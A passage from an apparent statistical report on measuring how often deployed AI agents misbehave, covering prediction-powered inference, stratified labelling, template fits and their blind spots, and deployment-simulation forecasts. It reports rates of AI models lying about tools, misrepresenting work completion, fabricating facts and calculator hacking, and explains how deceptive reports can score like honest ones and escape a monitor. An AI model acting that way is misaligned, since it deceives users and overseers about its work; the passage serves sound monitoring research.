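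*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, and that with a suitable λ its variance is no larger than that of an estimate from labels alone. Five positives are too few to determine λ well, but the developer can calculate it from the proxy error rates and a rough guess at π. A bad guess makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for how many labels a study needs, which reduce to the ordinary sample-size formulas when the predictions are uninformative. In the example, PPI++ would still need about 16,000 labels to reach a standard error of 0.05 points.

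### How the estimators compare on the same labels

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared these methods with the adjusted count when all use the same random labels. For a binary classifier, they prove that PPI++ with the best λ has the smallest variance achievable in large samples. PPI has a larger variance, and the adjusted count has the largest of the three. In the running example, an adjusted count that takes its error rates from 1,000 random labels has a standard error of about 0.42 points. The adjusted count uses the labels only to measure the TPR and FPR. It ignores how many labels were positive, which in a random sample is direct evidence about prevalence.

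The simulations used prevalences from 10% to 90%. PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than PPI intervals. With a poor judge that had a true positive rate of 0.6 and a false positive rate of 0.4, the adjusted count's intervals were about ten times as wide as the PPI++ intervals.

Chen and colleagues also used human votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with each of three rival chatbots, with 414 to 494 votes per pair. Two language models acted as judges, and the researchers treated a random 10% of the human votes as labelled. Over 1,000 random splits, the 90% intervals for Claude's win rate were on average 27 to 30 percentage points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with PPI and 76 to 96 with the adjusted count.

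The comparison leaves out the simplest method, using the labelled votes alone. With 41 to 49 votes, an ordinary 90% interval would be about 23 to 26 percentage points wide, so the judges seem to have added no useful precision. In half of the six combinations of judge and chatbot pair, the judge's TPR exceeded its FPR by only 0.14. With a gap that small, using the judge reduces the variance of the estimate by about 2%.

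### Choosing which transcripts to label

Scores help much more if the developer uses them to choose which runs to label. Stratified sampling divides the runs into groups, labels a random sample from each, and weights the results by group size:

estimate = Σ W_h × s_h, with variance Σ W_h² × s_h(1 − s_h) / n_h,

where W_h is group h's share of all runs, s_h its share of positives (estimated from the labels) and n_h the number of labels it receives.

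Suppose the developer labels 500 flagged and 500 unflagged runs. Flagged runs make up 1.395% of all runs, and 28.7% of them are positive. Unflagged runs make up the other 98.605%, and 0.10% of them are positive. The flagged group contributes 0.03 percentage points to the standard error and the unflagged group contributes 0.14, so the combined standard error is about 0.14 percentage points.

Almost all the uncertainty comes from false claims that the classifier missed. A sample of 500 unflagged runs contains 0.5 missed positives on average. About 60% of samples contain none, and the estimate is then about 0.40%. Each missed positive in the sample represents 197 runs and adds 0.20 percentage points to the estimate. An interval of two standard errors works badly here because a sample with no missed positives gives the unflagged group an estimated standard error of zero. Finding none in 500 is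 still compatible with a rate of up to 0.6% among unflagged runs, which is higher than the overall prevalence.

The best split gives each group labels in proportion to W_h × √(s_h(1 − s_h)). Here that is 167 flagged and 833 unflagged runs, which reduces the standard error to 0.12. Treating the four score bins as separate groups reduces it further, and the best split is then 589, 209, 141 and 61 labels from bins 1 to 4.

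| Use of 1,000 labels | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|
| Random sample with PPI, raw flags | 0.33 |
| Random sample, labels alone | 0.22 |
| Random sample with PPI++ | 0.20 |
| 500 flagged and 500 unflagged | 0.14 |
| 167 flagged and 833 unflagged | 0.12 |
| Best split over four bins | 0.08 |

The last design is about as precise as the template fit with its 11,000 proxy transcripts, and would reach a precision of 0.05 points with roughly 3,000 labels.

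The developer doesn't know the s_h in advance, so has to plan with proxy data or an earlier month's labels. If those are unrepresentative, the estimate becomes less precise but remains unbiased. Suppose the deployment TPR is 0.50 instead of 0.80 and the FPR is 0.013 instead of 0.010, a mismatch that raised the adjusted count to 0.69%. With 500 labels in each group, the stratified estimate still averages 0.50%, but its standard error rises from 0.14 to 0.22 percentage points.

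### Pinterest's daily measurement

Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, uses a finer version of this idea. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that has run daily for over a year. It estimates the share of views that go to content violating a policy. Instead of forming groups, it gives each item its own chance of selection, in proportion to

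views × (risk score + a small constant).

The constant keeps even the lowest-scoring items eligible. A language model labels the sampled items, and the system divides each item's views by its selection probability p:

estimate = Σ (views × label / p) / Σ (views / p).

This is the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator in ratio form. Views cancel out of views/p, so each sampled item's weight is roughly inversely proportional to its score. A violation scored 0.1 counts about nine times as much as one scored 0.9.

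Compared with sampling by views alone, this design found 6 to 11 times as many violations per label in three policy areas, but the precision of the estimates improved by less. In a simulation with a prevalence of about 0.5% and 10,000 labels, weighting by score raised the share of violations in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and narrowed the interval by 46%. Weighting by the fourth power of the score raised that share to 20%, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with weighting by the score itself. It was wider because violations with low scores almost never entered the sample, but had very large weights in the estimate when they did.

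To catch this problem, Pinterest tracks the effective sample size, (Σa)² / Σa², where a is the weight of each label, here views/p. It equals the number of labels when all the weights are equal and falls as they become more unequal. In the simulation, it was 43% of the number of labels when sampling was weighted by the score, 8% with the score squared and about 1% with the fourth power.

However, a low effective sample size doesn't always mean low precision. In the running example, labelling 500 flagged and 500 unflagged runs gives an effective sample size of only 514, but a more precise estimate than labelling 1,000 runs at random. Precision can also fall while the effective sample size hardly changes, as it did when Dobi and colleagues made the simulated risk score much less accurate. The estimate stayed unbiased, but the interval became 63% wider because the sample contained fewer violations.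 Pinterest therefore also monitors the number of violations found.

The typical budgets are 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day per policy area, enough to detect relative changes in prevalence of 5% to 6.5% from week to week. Few organisations could pay people to label on that scale. Dobi and colleagues report that using a language model cut the cost more than tenfold.

### One calibration for many experiments

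Even with this labelling budget, Pinterest can't measure every A/B experiment directly. At about 60,000 labels per version of the product per day, that would take around a billion labels a year for each category of content. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* describes a surrogate that needs fewer labels because it reuses the daily ones. Pinterest divides the risk score into buckets, uses the labelled sample to estimate a calibration curve over them, and averages the curve's probabilities over all the views of each version, taken from complete logs. Every experiment uses the same curve, so a new experiment needs no new labels. When a rare category has too few positives in the high buckets, Pinterest merges neighbouring buckets until each has enough labels and enough positives.

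In about 300 audits, the surrogate's 95% interval contained the estimate from direct labelling 92% of the time. Direct labelling also has sampling error, so even a perfect surrogate would fall short of 95%. One experiment tested filters for two categories. In the direct labels, one category fell from 3.61% to 2.91% of views and the other from 1.32% to 1.01%. The surrogate's estimates fell from 3.81% to 2.78% and from 1.36% to 0.87%, so both reductions were about 50% larger than in the direct labels. Chance could explain part of the difference, but the surrogate seems more reliable for the direction of an effect than for its size.

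The surrogate requires the calibration curve to be the same in every version of the product. The curve was generally stable across countries, but according to the paper, an image with a given score may be more likely to be AI-generated in an art category than in home decor.

The assumption is riskier for AI developers, because a new version of an AI agent writes new transcripts, while Pinterest's experiments often change only which items people see. Suppose the new version makes half as many false claims as the old one, while honest and false reports each score as before. Prevalence falls from 0.50% to 0.25%, but the old calibration would give an estimate of 0.40%, missing more than half of the improvement, because runs with high scores are now less likely to be positive.

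### Correcting a classifier trained elsewhere

Sometimes a developer has labelled deployment transcripts that aren't a random sample. Public health researchers face this problem when they estimate causes of death in countries with few autopsies. They interview relatives about the symptoms before death, and a classifier assigns a cause. The symptoms people report for a given cause differ between countries, so the classifier's error rates in one country may not hold in another. Hospitals can supply records of some deaths with known causes, but the mix of causes in hospitals differs from the mix in the wider population.

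Fiksel, Datta and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Bayes Quantification Learning under Dataset Shift*, use these local deaths only to estimate how often the classifier assigns each cause when the true cause is different. They combine those rates with the causes it assigns to all the unlabelled deaths. Their method assumes that a given cause produces the same distribution of symptoms in labelled and unlabelled deaths from the same population, but it allows the mix of causes to differ. With two classes, the method amounts to an adjusted count with the TPR and FPR measured locally.

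Error rates estimated from a few labels are noisy, so the method starts from a prior guess and gives it less weight as labels accumulate. The prior can favour no correction or the error rates from the original training data. Suppose the FPR in the running example is 1.0% in the proxy data but 1.3% in deployment. A developer could treat the proxy rate as 10 false positives in 1,000 negative transcripts. If the classifier then flagged 26 of 2,000 deployment negatives, the combined rate would be (10 + 26) / 3,000, or 1.2%. Using this rate instead of the proxy rate would lower the adjusted count from 0.88% to 0.63%, closer to the true 0.50%.

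Fiksel and colleagues tested the method on deaths in India, Mexico, the Philippines and Tanzania. They trained four classifiers on three countries at a time and estimated the shares of deaths from five broad causes in the fourth. Correcting the estimates with error rates from the other three countries was worse than not correcting them in almost every case. Adding 25 local labels, about five per cause, did not help. The estimates improved substantially with 100 labels and kept improving up to 400. With enough labels, combining all four classifiers did about as well as using the best one, or better, and avoided the risk of choosing a bad one.

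An AI developer might use this approach with false claims that users have reported. It would work if users report subtle false claims as readily as blatant ones. If they mostly notice the blatant ones, which the classifier also catches easily, the measured TPR will be too high and the estimated rate too low. When the labels are a random sample, the developer should use PPI++ or stratification instead, because those methods also use the share of positives in the sample.

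### When the labels are wrong

People and language models both make mistakes when labelling, but every method in this section treats their labels as the truth. These mistakes bias the estimate just as a classifier's errors bias the raw count of flags. Dobi and colleagues calculate that, at a prevalence of 0.1%, a labeller with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of only 0.1% would make the measured rate 90% too high. In the running example, the same labeller would give 0.55% instead of 0.50%. A labeller with the same TPR but an FPR of 1% would give about 1.4%, which is no better than the raw count of flags.

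Stratified sampling can magnify these mistakes. With the best split over four bins, each label in bin 1 stands for about 160 runs. If the labeller wrongly marks one negative in a thousand as positive, the 589 labels in that bin will produce on average about 0.6 false positives but only 0.16 true positives. Someone should therefore check every positive among the low-scoring runs, which takes little work because there will be very few. Checking only the positives leaves the labeller's misses uncorrected, but these matter less because missing a tenth of false claims lowers the estimate by only a tenth.

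Before it publishes a new measurement, Pinterest tests its labelling model against examples labelled by policy experts and against the majority vote of three human reviewers. People then re-label a random part of each day's sample, chosen with the same kind of probabilities as the sample itself. If widely viewed items are also harder to label, error rates from a convenient test set would be wrong for the sample. Pinterest applies the adjusted count to the model's labels when the false positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured prevalence. If the measured rate jumps, Pinterest labels the same items again and sends the most influential positives to experts.

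A single human reviewer also makes errors. In two policy areas, the majority vote of three reviewers scored 3.4 and 2.7 points higher than one reviewer on F1, a measure that combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) and the TPR. Language models varied more, and in one area their TPRs ranged from 14 points below the single reviewer's to 4 points above. The audits of the surrogate cannot reveal the labelling model's errors, because the surrogate and the direct estimates both rely on that model.

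Some apparent mistakes are disagreements about where to draw the line. Dobi and colleagues found that content wrongly labelled as a violation was usually borderline. Fiksel and colleagues let doctors who are unsure of the cause of death split the probability among several causes. A developer could likewise record a 30% chance that a vague report is a false claim and count it as 0.3 of a positive. This works only if about 30% of such reports are false claims. In simulations where the probabilities were accurate in this sense, using them instead of known causes of death lowered the accuracy score by up to 10%. If labellers disagree about the definition itself, reporting separate estimates for a strict and a lenient reading is clearer.

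### What privacy allows

Pinterest's labelling model sees content and metadata but not user identities. The company keeps samples and labels in access-controlled tables for a limited time, and uses the labels only for measurement, never to act against content or users. AI transcripts are harder to protect because people may reveal their identity in the conversation. Removing identifying details helps, but it can also remove context that a labeller needs.

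A developer might have a language model label transcripts inside the developer's own systems and have people check only those that users have agreed to share. Users who agree may differ from those who refuse, so the labeller's error rates on shared transcripts may not apply to the rest. If some users opt out of labelling altogether, the estimate doesn't cover them. Suppose they account for 10% of the runs in the example and 2% of their runs contain a false claim. The labelled sample would then give an estimate of 0.33% on average, while the rate over all runs is 0.50%.

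An outside auditor can check much of a stratified estimate without seeing private text. For each score bin, the auditor needs only the number of runs, the number labelled and the number found positive, so twelve numbers are enough to recalculate the estimate and its interval in the running example. The auditor can't tell from these counts whether the developer drew the runs at random or labelled them correctly. To verify that, the auditor would have to choose the runs independently and read at least some of them under a confidentiality agreement. If nobody may read any deployment transcripts, the developer has to use methods that need no deployment labels.

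## Testing and bounding mismatch without deployment labels

If nobody can label deployment transcripts, the developer can still check whether the proxy templates fit the deployment scores and report a range that allows for wrong templates. Both approaches depend on assumptions, because some mismatches can't be detected from the scores.

### Goodness of fit

A template fit always returns a best value of π, even if no value reproduces the deployment histogram. A goodness-of-fit test measures how far the observed counts n_b are from the fitted counts f_b. A common statistic is

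G = 2 × Σ n_b × ln(n_b / f_b),

which is zero for a perfect fit. If the templates are right and the counts are large, G follows a chi-squared distribution. The running example has three independent bin shares and one fitted parameter, which leaves two degrees of freedom, and G then exceeds 6.0 in only 5% of samples. When the templates are noisy, the analyst adds similar terms for the proxy counts. Dembinski and Abdelmotteleb scale their likelihoods so that the minimum itself has a chi-squared distribution in large samples and can serve as the test statistic.

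The table shows the result for three mismatches when the true prevalence is 0.5%. The last column allows for the limited size of the proxy samples. Chance variation would add about 2 to each value of G on average.

| Difference in deployment | Estimate with exact templates | G, exact templates | G, noisy templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in 1,000 negatives move from bin 1 to bin 3 | 0.62% | 69 | 7 |
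| 3 in 1,000 negatives move from bin 1 to bin 4 | 1.00% | 23 | 3 |
| 5 in 1,000 negatives score like positives | 1.00% | 0 | 0 |

The test is most sensitive to the mismatch that harms the estimate least. It can detect negatives that move to bin 3, because they put more runs there than any mixture of the templates predicts. But negatives that move to bin 4 look like extra positives, so the test would usually miss them with the example's proxy samples.

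### The blind spot

The mismatch in the last row is invisible however much data the developer collects. Suppose a share ε of deployment negatives score exactly as positives do, so that the true distribution for negatives is p0 + ε × (p1 − p0). The deployment scores then have the distribution

m = π × p1 + (1 − π) × [p0 + ε × (p1 − p0)] = p0 + [π + (1 − π) × ε] × (p1 − p0).

This is exactly what the proxy templates predict for a prevalence of π + (1 − π) × ε. The fit returns that value and matches every bin, so the whole error ends up in the estimate. With ε = 0.5%, the estimate is 0.9975% instead of the true 0.5%.

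Positives can cause the same problem. If a share δ of them score exactly like negatives, the fit returns π × (1 − δ), again with G = 0. If 40% of real false claims scored like ordinary honest reports, the developer would get a perfect fit and an estimate of 0.30%.

Any small error in a template is the sum of a multiple of p1 − p0 and a remainder. In a likelihood fit, the multiple shifts the estimate of π, while the remainder worsens the fit and leaves the estimate unchanged. The test therefore detects only the part of the error that doesn't affect the estimate. A poor fit is still a useful warning, because whatever changed the scores probably also changed them in ways that affect the estimate. A good fit is much weaker evidence that the templates are correct. A second classifier that relies on different features might expose some of the lookalikes, because honest runs that score high on one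 classifier need not score high as often on the other.

A poor fit also doesn't prove that the estimate is wrong. Tasche (2014), in *Exact fit of simple finite mixture models*, proves that if a likelihood fit gives a prevalence strictly between 0 and 1, some other pair of templates with the same ratio p1/p0 at every score fits the data exactly at that prevalence. In the table's first row, the estimate of 0.62% would be correct if bins 3 and 4 held 1.12% and 0.085% of deployment negatives, and 37% and 43% of positives. The developer cannot tell from the scores whether this happened or whether negatives simply moved to bin 3.

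### Letting the templates change shape

Particle physicists expect their simulations to be somewhat wrong, so they also simulate the alternatives. Conway gives the example of a detector's energy scale, which can shift all the measured jet energies in one direction. The analyst raises and lowers the scale by one standard deviation and reruns the simulation, which gives two shifted templates, p0⁺ and p0⁻. A nuisance parameter α then controls how far the negatives' template moves between them:

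p0_b(α) = p0_b + α × (p0⁺_b − p0⁻_b) / 2.

For the running example, the log-likelihood becomes

log L(π, α) = Σ n_b × ln[π × p1_b + (1 − π) × p0_b(α)] − α²/2 + a constant.

The term α²/2 penalises moving away from the original template. Feickert and colleagues explain that such a constraint can represent a separate measurement of the parameter. Unlike the per-bin parameters for sampling noise, α moves all bins together, and collecting more proxy data of the same kind does not reduce the range of α.

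The straight-line formula reproduces the shifted templates at α = ±1 only if they lie equally far on either side of the original. Conway therefore draws a quadratic curve through all three templates and extends it with straight lines below α = −1 and above α = 1. The pyhf tutorial gives an example of unequal shifts, in which a change of one standard deviation raises the background by 30% or lowers it by 20%.

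Suppose the developer builds one alternative set of negatives from long, messy tasks and another from short, tidy ones. The classifier flags 1.2% of the first set and 0.8% of the second, compared with 1.0% of the original proxy negatives. The developer treats these as shifts of one standard deviation, so FPR = 0.010 + 0.002 × α. With runs only flagged or unflagged, the expected flag rate is

0.80 × π + (1 − π) × (0.010 + 0.002 × α).

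For any α, some π reproduces the observed 1.395%. The data therefore provide no information about α, and the penalty keeps the best value of α at zero. The estimate of π stays at 0.50%, but the same flags would give an estimate of 0.25% at α = 1 and 0.75% at α = −1. This uncertainty contributes a standard error of about 0.25 points, which brings the total to 0.29 when combined with the 0.134 points from sampling. The 95% interval widens from 0.24%–0.76% to −0.06%–1.06%, so the developer can no longer rule out that the behaviour is absent.

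Fitting all four bins can do better, depending on which bin the extra suspicious negatives fall in. If α = 1 moves 2 in 1,000 negatives from bin 1 to bin 3, the interval barely widens, because that change doesn't resemble extra positives and the data can limit α. The standard error grows by more than half if α = 1 instead moves 1 in 2,000 negatives from bin 1 to bin 4.

### Choosing the alternatives

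The width of the interval depends on a judgement about how wrong the proxy data could be. If the developer decided that FPRs of 0.8% and 1.2% were two standard deviations from the original instead of one, the interval would shrink to 0.14%–0.86% without any new evidence. *Practical Statistics for the LHC* (2015) warns that some theoretical uncertainties have no separate measurement behind them, even in principle, so physicists must take care when giving them constraint terms. An AI developer has the same difficulty with the gap between simulated and real users, which has no established standard deviation.

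Comparing two alternatives also gives little information about what lies between or beyond them. *A simultaneous unbinned differential cross section measurement of twenty-four Z+jets kinematic observables* (2024), from the ATLAS detector at CERN, discusses uncertainties from comparing just two models. Analysts normally assume that such an uncertainty moves all bins together, but the true correlation is unknown. When there are few bins, the paper suggests giving each bin its own parameter, so a four-bin histogram would have four. It says that analysts must test any such assumption on simulated data before using it on real data.

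Changes can also interact. Long tasks and irritated users, for example, might each raise the FPR slightly but raise it much more together. According to *Factorizable Normalizing Flows for parameter-dependent density morphing* (2026), analyses at the Large Hadron Collider usually treat each source of error separately. This works with hundreds of parameters but neglects correlations, which can bias the fit. In simulations from a companion study, *Profiling systematic uncertainties in Simulation-Based Inference with Factorizable Normalizing Flows* (2026), an imperfect model of such changes gave uncertainty regions of the right size but with the wrong centre.

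The alternative templates are noisy too, as *Gaussian Process Eigenmodes for Statistical and Systematic Uncertainties in Template Fits* (2026) notes. In the running example, an alternative set could have 14 negatives in bin 4 instead of 10 by chance, and the fit would treat the difference as a real change of shape.

The most serious danger is that none of the alternatives resembles real data. In *A Cautionary Tale of Decorrelating Theory Uncertainties*, Ghosh and Nachman (2021) studied a classifier that separates W bosons from ordinary sprays of particles. They used three programs, Pythia, Herwig and Sherpa, to simulate how the particles form. Physicists often have only two such programs and take the difference between them as the uncertainty. With the classifier set to keep 10% of W bosons, its performance on ordinary sprays differed by about 40% between Pythia and Herwig.

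Ghosh and Nachman then trained a classifier to give similar scores to events from Pythia and Herwig. The difference between those programs fell to about 20%, but the difference between Pythia and Sherpa hardly changed. An analyst without Sherpa would have concluded that the uncertainty had halved. In another experiment, they trained a classifier to ignore an adjustable scale in an approximate calculation. Varying that scale then changed the results less than half as much as before, but the gap to a more accurate calculation stayed the same or grew.

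An AI developer could make the same mistake by training a classifier until two sets of simulated conversations gave the same FPR. Agreement between simulators does not show that either resembles real users. Mehri and colleagues found that mixing conversations from two user simulators brought them only slightly closer to real ones. It would be safer to hold one source of proxy data out of both training and the choice of alternatives, then check whether the interval covers the result from that source.

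### Negatives taken from deployment

Almost all deployment runs are negatives, so the developer could use runs from an earlier month as the negatives' template. This would avoid simulated users and artificial tasks. The drawback is that the earlier month also contains positives. If its prevalence was π0, its scores have the distribution q = π0 × p1 + (1 − π0) × p0. The fit looks for a weight λ such that

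π × p1 + (1 − π) × p0 = λ × p1 + (1 − λ) × q.

Matching the amount of p0 on both sides gives 1 − π = (1 − λ) × (1 − π0), and therefore

λ = (π − π0) / (1 − π0).

For a rare behaviour, λ is nearly the change in prevalence, π − π0. If the true rate was 0.5% last month and is 1.0% now, the fit returns 0.503%. If the rate has instead fallen to 0.25%, the fit returns −0.251%, so the developer must allow negative values. If nothing has changed, the fit returns zero, however common the behaviour is.

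To recover the current level, the developer needs π0 from another source. If the developer knows only that π0 was between 0% and 1%, an estimated λ of 0.5% means that the current prevalence is between 0.5% and about 1.5%. The developer could lower π0 by choosing earlier runs that are unlikely to contain the behaviour, such as those whose logs show that the agent ran the tests. But reports from those runs might score differently from honest reports in which the agent admits to skipping the tests, which would create a new mismatch.

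Physicists who build a background template from real data still allow for remaining errors. *Non-Parametric Data-Driven Background Modelling using Conditional Probabilities* (2021) describes a model whose shape can be adjusted in three ways, each controlled by a parameter. To measure the effect of each adjustment, the researchers fixed its parameter above or below the best value by the size of its uncertainty, then repeated the fit. A developer could do the same to see which uncertainty about the negatives affects π most.

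### When no positive template is trustworthy

A developer may trust the negatives' template but doubt that induced false claims resemble real ones. The data then give a lower bound on the prevalence. Negatives alone put (1 − π) × p0_b of all runs in bin b, and that cannot exceed the observed share m_b. So 1 − π is at most m_b / p0_b in every bin, and

π ≥ 1 − min(m_b / p0_b).

In the running example, the four ratios are 0.995, 1.014, 1.161 and 3.5. The smallest comes from bin 1, which contains 94.55% of deployment runs and 95% of negatives. The bound is therefore 1 − 0.9455/0.95, or about 0.47%. The range given earlier for a fit without proxy positives ran from this value to 100%.

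This result assumes the shares are known exactly. With 10,000 proxy negatives, the bin 1 bound has a standard error of about 0.24 points, half the size of the bound. A one-sided 95% limit based on bin 1 alone is only about 0.08%. With a million proxy negatives, that limit would rise to about 0.34%.

Taking the minimum ratio over several noisy bins is worse. If chance put 430 proxy negatives in bin 2 instead of 400, the ratio there would be 0.943 and the supposed lower bound would be 5.7%, more than ten times the true prevalence. Bin 2 would give a smaller ratio than bin 1 in about a third of samples, and the calculated bounds would average more than twice the true prevalence. The developer should choose the bin in advance or use a limit that accounts for the search over bins. A mismatch in the negatives would also invalidate the bound. If only 94.7% of real negatives fell in bin 1, the calculation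 would give 0.79%, which is above the true prevalence.

Machine-learning researchers call this problem mixture proportion estimation. *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (2023) credits the formula for the largest possible share of a known component to Blanchard and colleagues, who published it in 2010. They also gave a condition, called irreducibility, under which the bound is exact. Here it means that the distribution of positives is not a mixture that includes the negatives' distribution. *Rethinking Class-Prior Estimation for Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2020) gives a short proof that the share is not identifiable without such a restriction. In the running example, the argument is that the developer could take any valid split of the runs, count some of the negatives as positives, and reproduce the data equally well.

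With a histogram, irreducibility requires a bin that contains negatives but no positives. The example falls slightly short, because bin 1 contains 5% of positives and 95% of negatives. In general, the bound equals

π × (1 − min(p1_b / p0_b)),

which here is 0.5% × (1 − 0.05/0.95), or 0.47%. If 40% of real false claims scored exactly like honest reports, it would be 0.28%. Irreducibility seems a strong assumption for deception, since some lies may look completely ordinary to the classifier.

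Even if the condition holds, the estimate can be poor. *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* (2013) gives an estimator that converges to the bound as both samples grow, whatever the distributions, but convergence can be arbitrarily slow in the worst case (*Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning*, 2021).

### A bound without either template

Herley (2026), in *Estimating the Amount of Script-generated Traffic in a Mixture*, derives a bound on how much web traffic comes from bots imitating people. His method needs no examples of bot or human traffic, but it requires two features that are independent in the clean traffic, such as time and location if the geographic mix of visitors stays the same over time.

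Suppose 40% of visits come from country A by day, 40% from A by night, 5% from country B by day and 15% from B by night. If clean visits have the same split between day and night in both countries, they can make up at most 90% of the traffic. They reach 90% when all visits from A are clean. Those visits are evenly split, so clean visits from B must be too, which limits them to 5% by day and 5% by night. At least 10% of the traffic must therefore be bots.

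For larger tables, Herley finds the largest clean component by searching over rank-one matrices, which are tables where each entry is the product of a value for its row and a value for its column. He also derives confidence intervals, because sampling noise makes even independent features look slightly dependent. On Twitter, the method estimated that bots made up more than 90% of the followers of accounts that were for sale with large followings. The estimate was below 20% for several academic conferences and well-known researchers.

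An AI developer would need two features that are independent among honest runs but not among all runs. The hour of day and the classifier's score might work if false claims came in bursts, but not if they were equally common at all hours. Separating accounts with over 90% bots from those with under 20% is much easier than detecting a behaviour in 0.5% of runs.

### Ranges for the error rates

The developer can get both a lower and an upper bound by stating the range in which each error rate could lie. The adjusted count falls as either error rate rises, provided that the flag rate is between the FPR and the TPR. Its extremes therefore occur when both error rates are at the top or both at the bottom of their ranges. Suppose the developer believes that the TPR is between 0.4 and 0.9 and the FPR between 0.008 and 0.012. The bounds are

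lowest: (0.01395 − 0.012) / (0.9 − 0.012) = 0.22%,

highest: (0.01395 − 0.008) / (0.4 − 0.008) = 1.5%.

Allowing for sampling error in the flag rate widens the range to 0.14%–1.7%. With the TPR fixed at 0.80, uncertainty in the FPR alone would give a range of 0.25%–0.75%. With the FPR fixed at 0.010, uncertainty in the TPR alone would give 0.44%–1.0%. A wide range for the TPR mainly raises the upper bound. The lower bound depends mostly on the FPR and falls to zero if the FPR could be as high as 1.4%.

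A developer who knows nothing about the FPR can still set an upper bound by assuming that every flag is correct. With a TPR of at least 0.4, the prevalence is at most 0.01395 / 0.4, or 3.5%. This could show that a behaviour is less common than feared, but the developer must have reason to believe the classifier catches at least 40% of real cases.

### Constraining a judge's error rates

In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate a failure rate from a few responses labelled by both people and a language-model judge, and many labelled by the judge alone. Their method finds the failure rate, TPR and FPR that make all the labels most likely, while keeping TPR and FPR within set intervals. The intervals steady the estimate when human labels are scarce. Without them, the method has the same large-sample variance as PPI++, the tuned combination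 of labels and classifier flags from the previous section.

By default, Shen and colleagues calculate the intervals from the human labels, so the method still requires labelling the system under study. Their 75% credible intervals are narrow and will often exclude the true error rate. The intervals reduce random variation but add some bias, and they do not guarantee a bound.

When estimating a classifier's error rate on a set of toxic online comments, the constraints reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and another standard method. The improvement was also about 9% on unsafe responses from the Alpaca-7B model. Dividing the data by the judge's confidence and fitting each part separately reduced the mean squared error by up to about 23% on the comments and just over 30% on the Alpaca-7B responses. A 9% reduction in squared error makes the typical error about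 5% smaller, and a 30% reduction makes it about 16% smaller. The gains were largest when there were few human labels.

They are less certain for rare behaviours. The method's simulations used failure rates of 40% to 60%, and Shen and colleagues warn that a small sample with few examples of the rarer class may only weakly identify the error rates. Suppose the developer labels 1,000 random runs and finds false claims in five. The classifier flagged four of those five and ten of the 995 others. The 75% intervals are about 0.52 to 0.89 for the TPR and 0.7% to 1.5% for the FPR. On their own, these intervals and the overall flag rate are consistent with any prevalence from 0% to 1.3%.

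Shen and colleagues also calculate when fixing the error rates at assumed values improves the estimate. Applied to the running example with 1,000 random labels, their formulas give a standard error of 0.20 points without constraints and 0.046 points with both rates fixed at their true values. If only the FPR is wrong, fixing the rates still reduces the total error as long as the assumed FPR is within about 0.16 points of the true one. Assuming an FPR of 1.0% when the true rate is 1.3% would therefore make the estimate worse than one without constraints. If only the TPR is wrong, any assumed value from about 0.6 to 1 improves the estimate.

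## Rates that have been estimated for AI systems in use

Most published rates for AI systems in use are raw counts of flags. Corrections and mixture fits appear mainly in studies of a related question, how much text people write with the help of AI. Several of these studies compare their estimates with later outcomes or known mixtures, which roughly indicates the size of their errors.

### Forecasts from past conversations

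Williams and colleagues wanted to predict how often a new model would misbehave in ChatGPT before OpenAI released it. Their method, deployment simulation, starts from conversations that users had with an earlier model. They pick a user message at random, delete everything after it, and have the new model write the next response. The language model GPT-5 Thinking then grades each response for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share it flags is the forecast. After the release, they grade the new model's real responses in the same way.

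The model under study produced these simulated responses in situations that real users created. The sample covers only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and excludes business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files.

The main test was on GPT-5.4. The researchers registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release, and replaced them on 20 April after improving the simulation. The final forecasts therefore came after the release, but before the researchers first looked at the outcomes on 21 April. They later corrected two errors in the figures for the comparison methods, and both corrections made deployment simulation look worse.

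The table shows rates for eight of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 responses. The last column gives the larger of the forecast and actual rates divided by the smaller.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 rate | GPT-5.4 forecast | GPT-5.4 actual rate | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 |
| Misrepresenting work completion | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 | 1.1 |
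| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

Fifteen of the 20 forecasts were within a factor of two of the actual rate, and the median error factor was about 1.5. But predicting that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 would have given almost the same median. On the scoring rule the researchers had registered in advance, the simulation did not beat that simple prediction (p = 0.66). It did better where behaviour changed, coming closer than the simple prediction in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. One of the eight was lying about tools, whose rate more than tripled.

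The researchers also compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that had provoked bad responses before. Over three releases, 13 rates of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and the usual tests predicted 7. The usual tests are also a poor guide to absolute rates. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe responses to 21% of the difficult harassment prompts, compared with about 0.06% of responses in ordinary use.

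Over three releases and 20 categories, forecasts and outcomes had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some categories are more than a hundred times as common as others, so even a forecast that only put them in roughly the right order would have a high correlation.

### Where the forecast errors came from

The forecasts can be wrong because users of the new model have different conversations from users of the old one, or because the simulated environment differs from the real product. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by also regenerating responses to GPT-5.4's own conversations.

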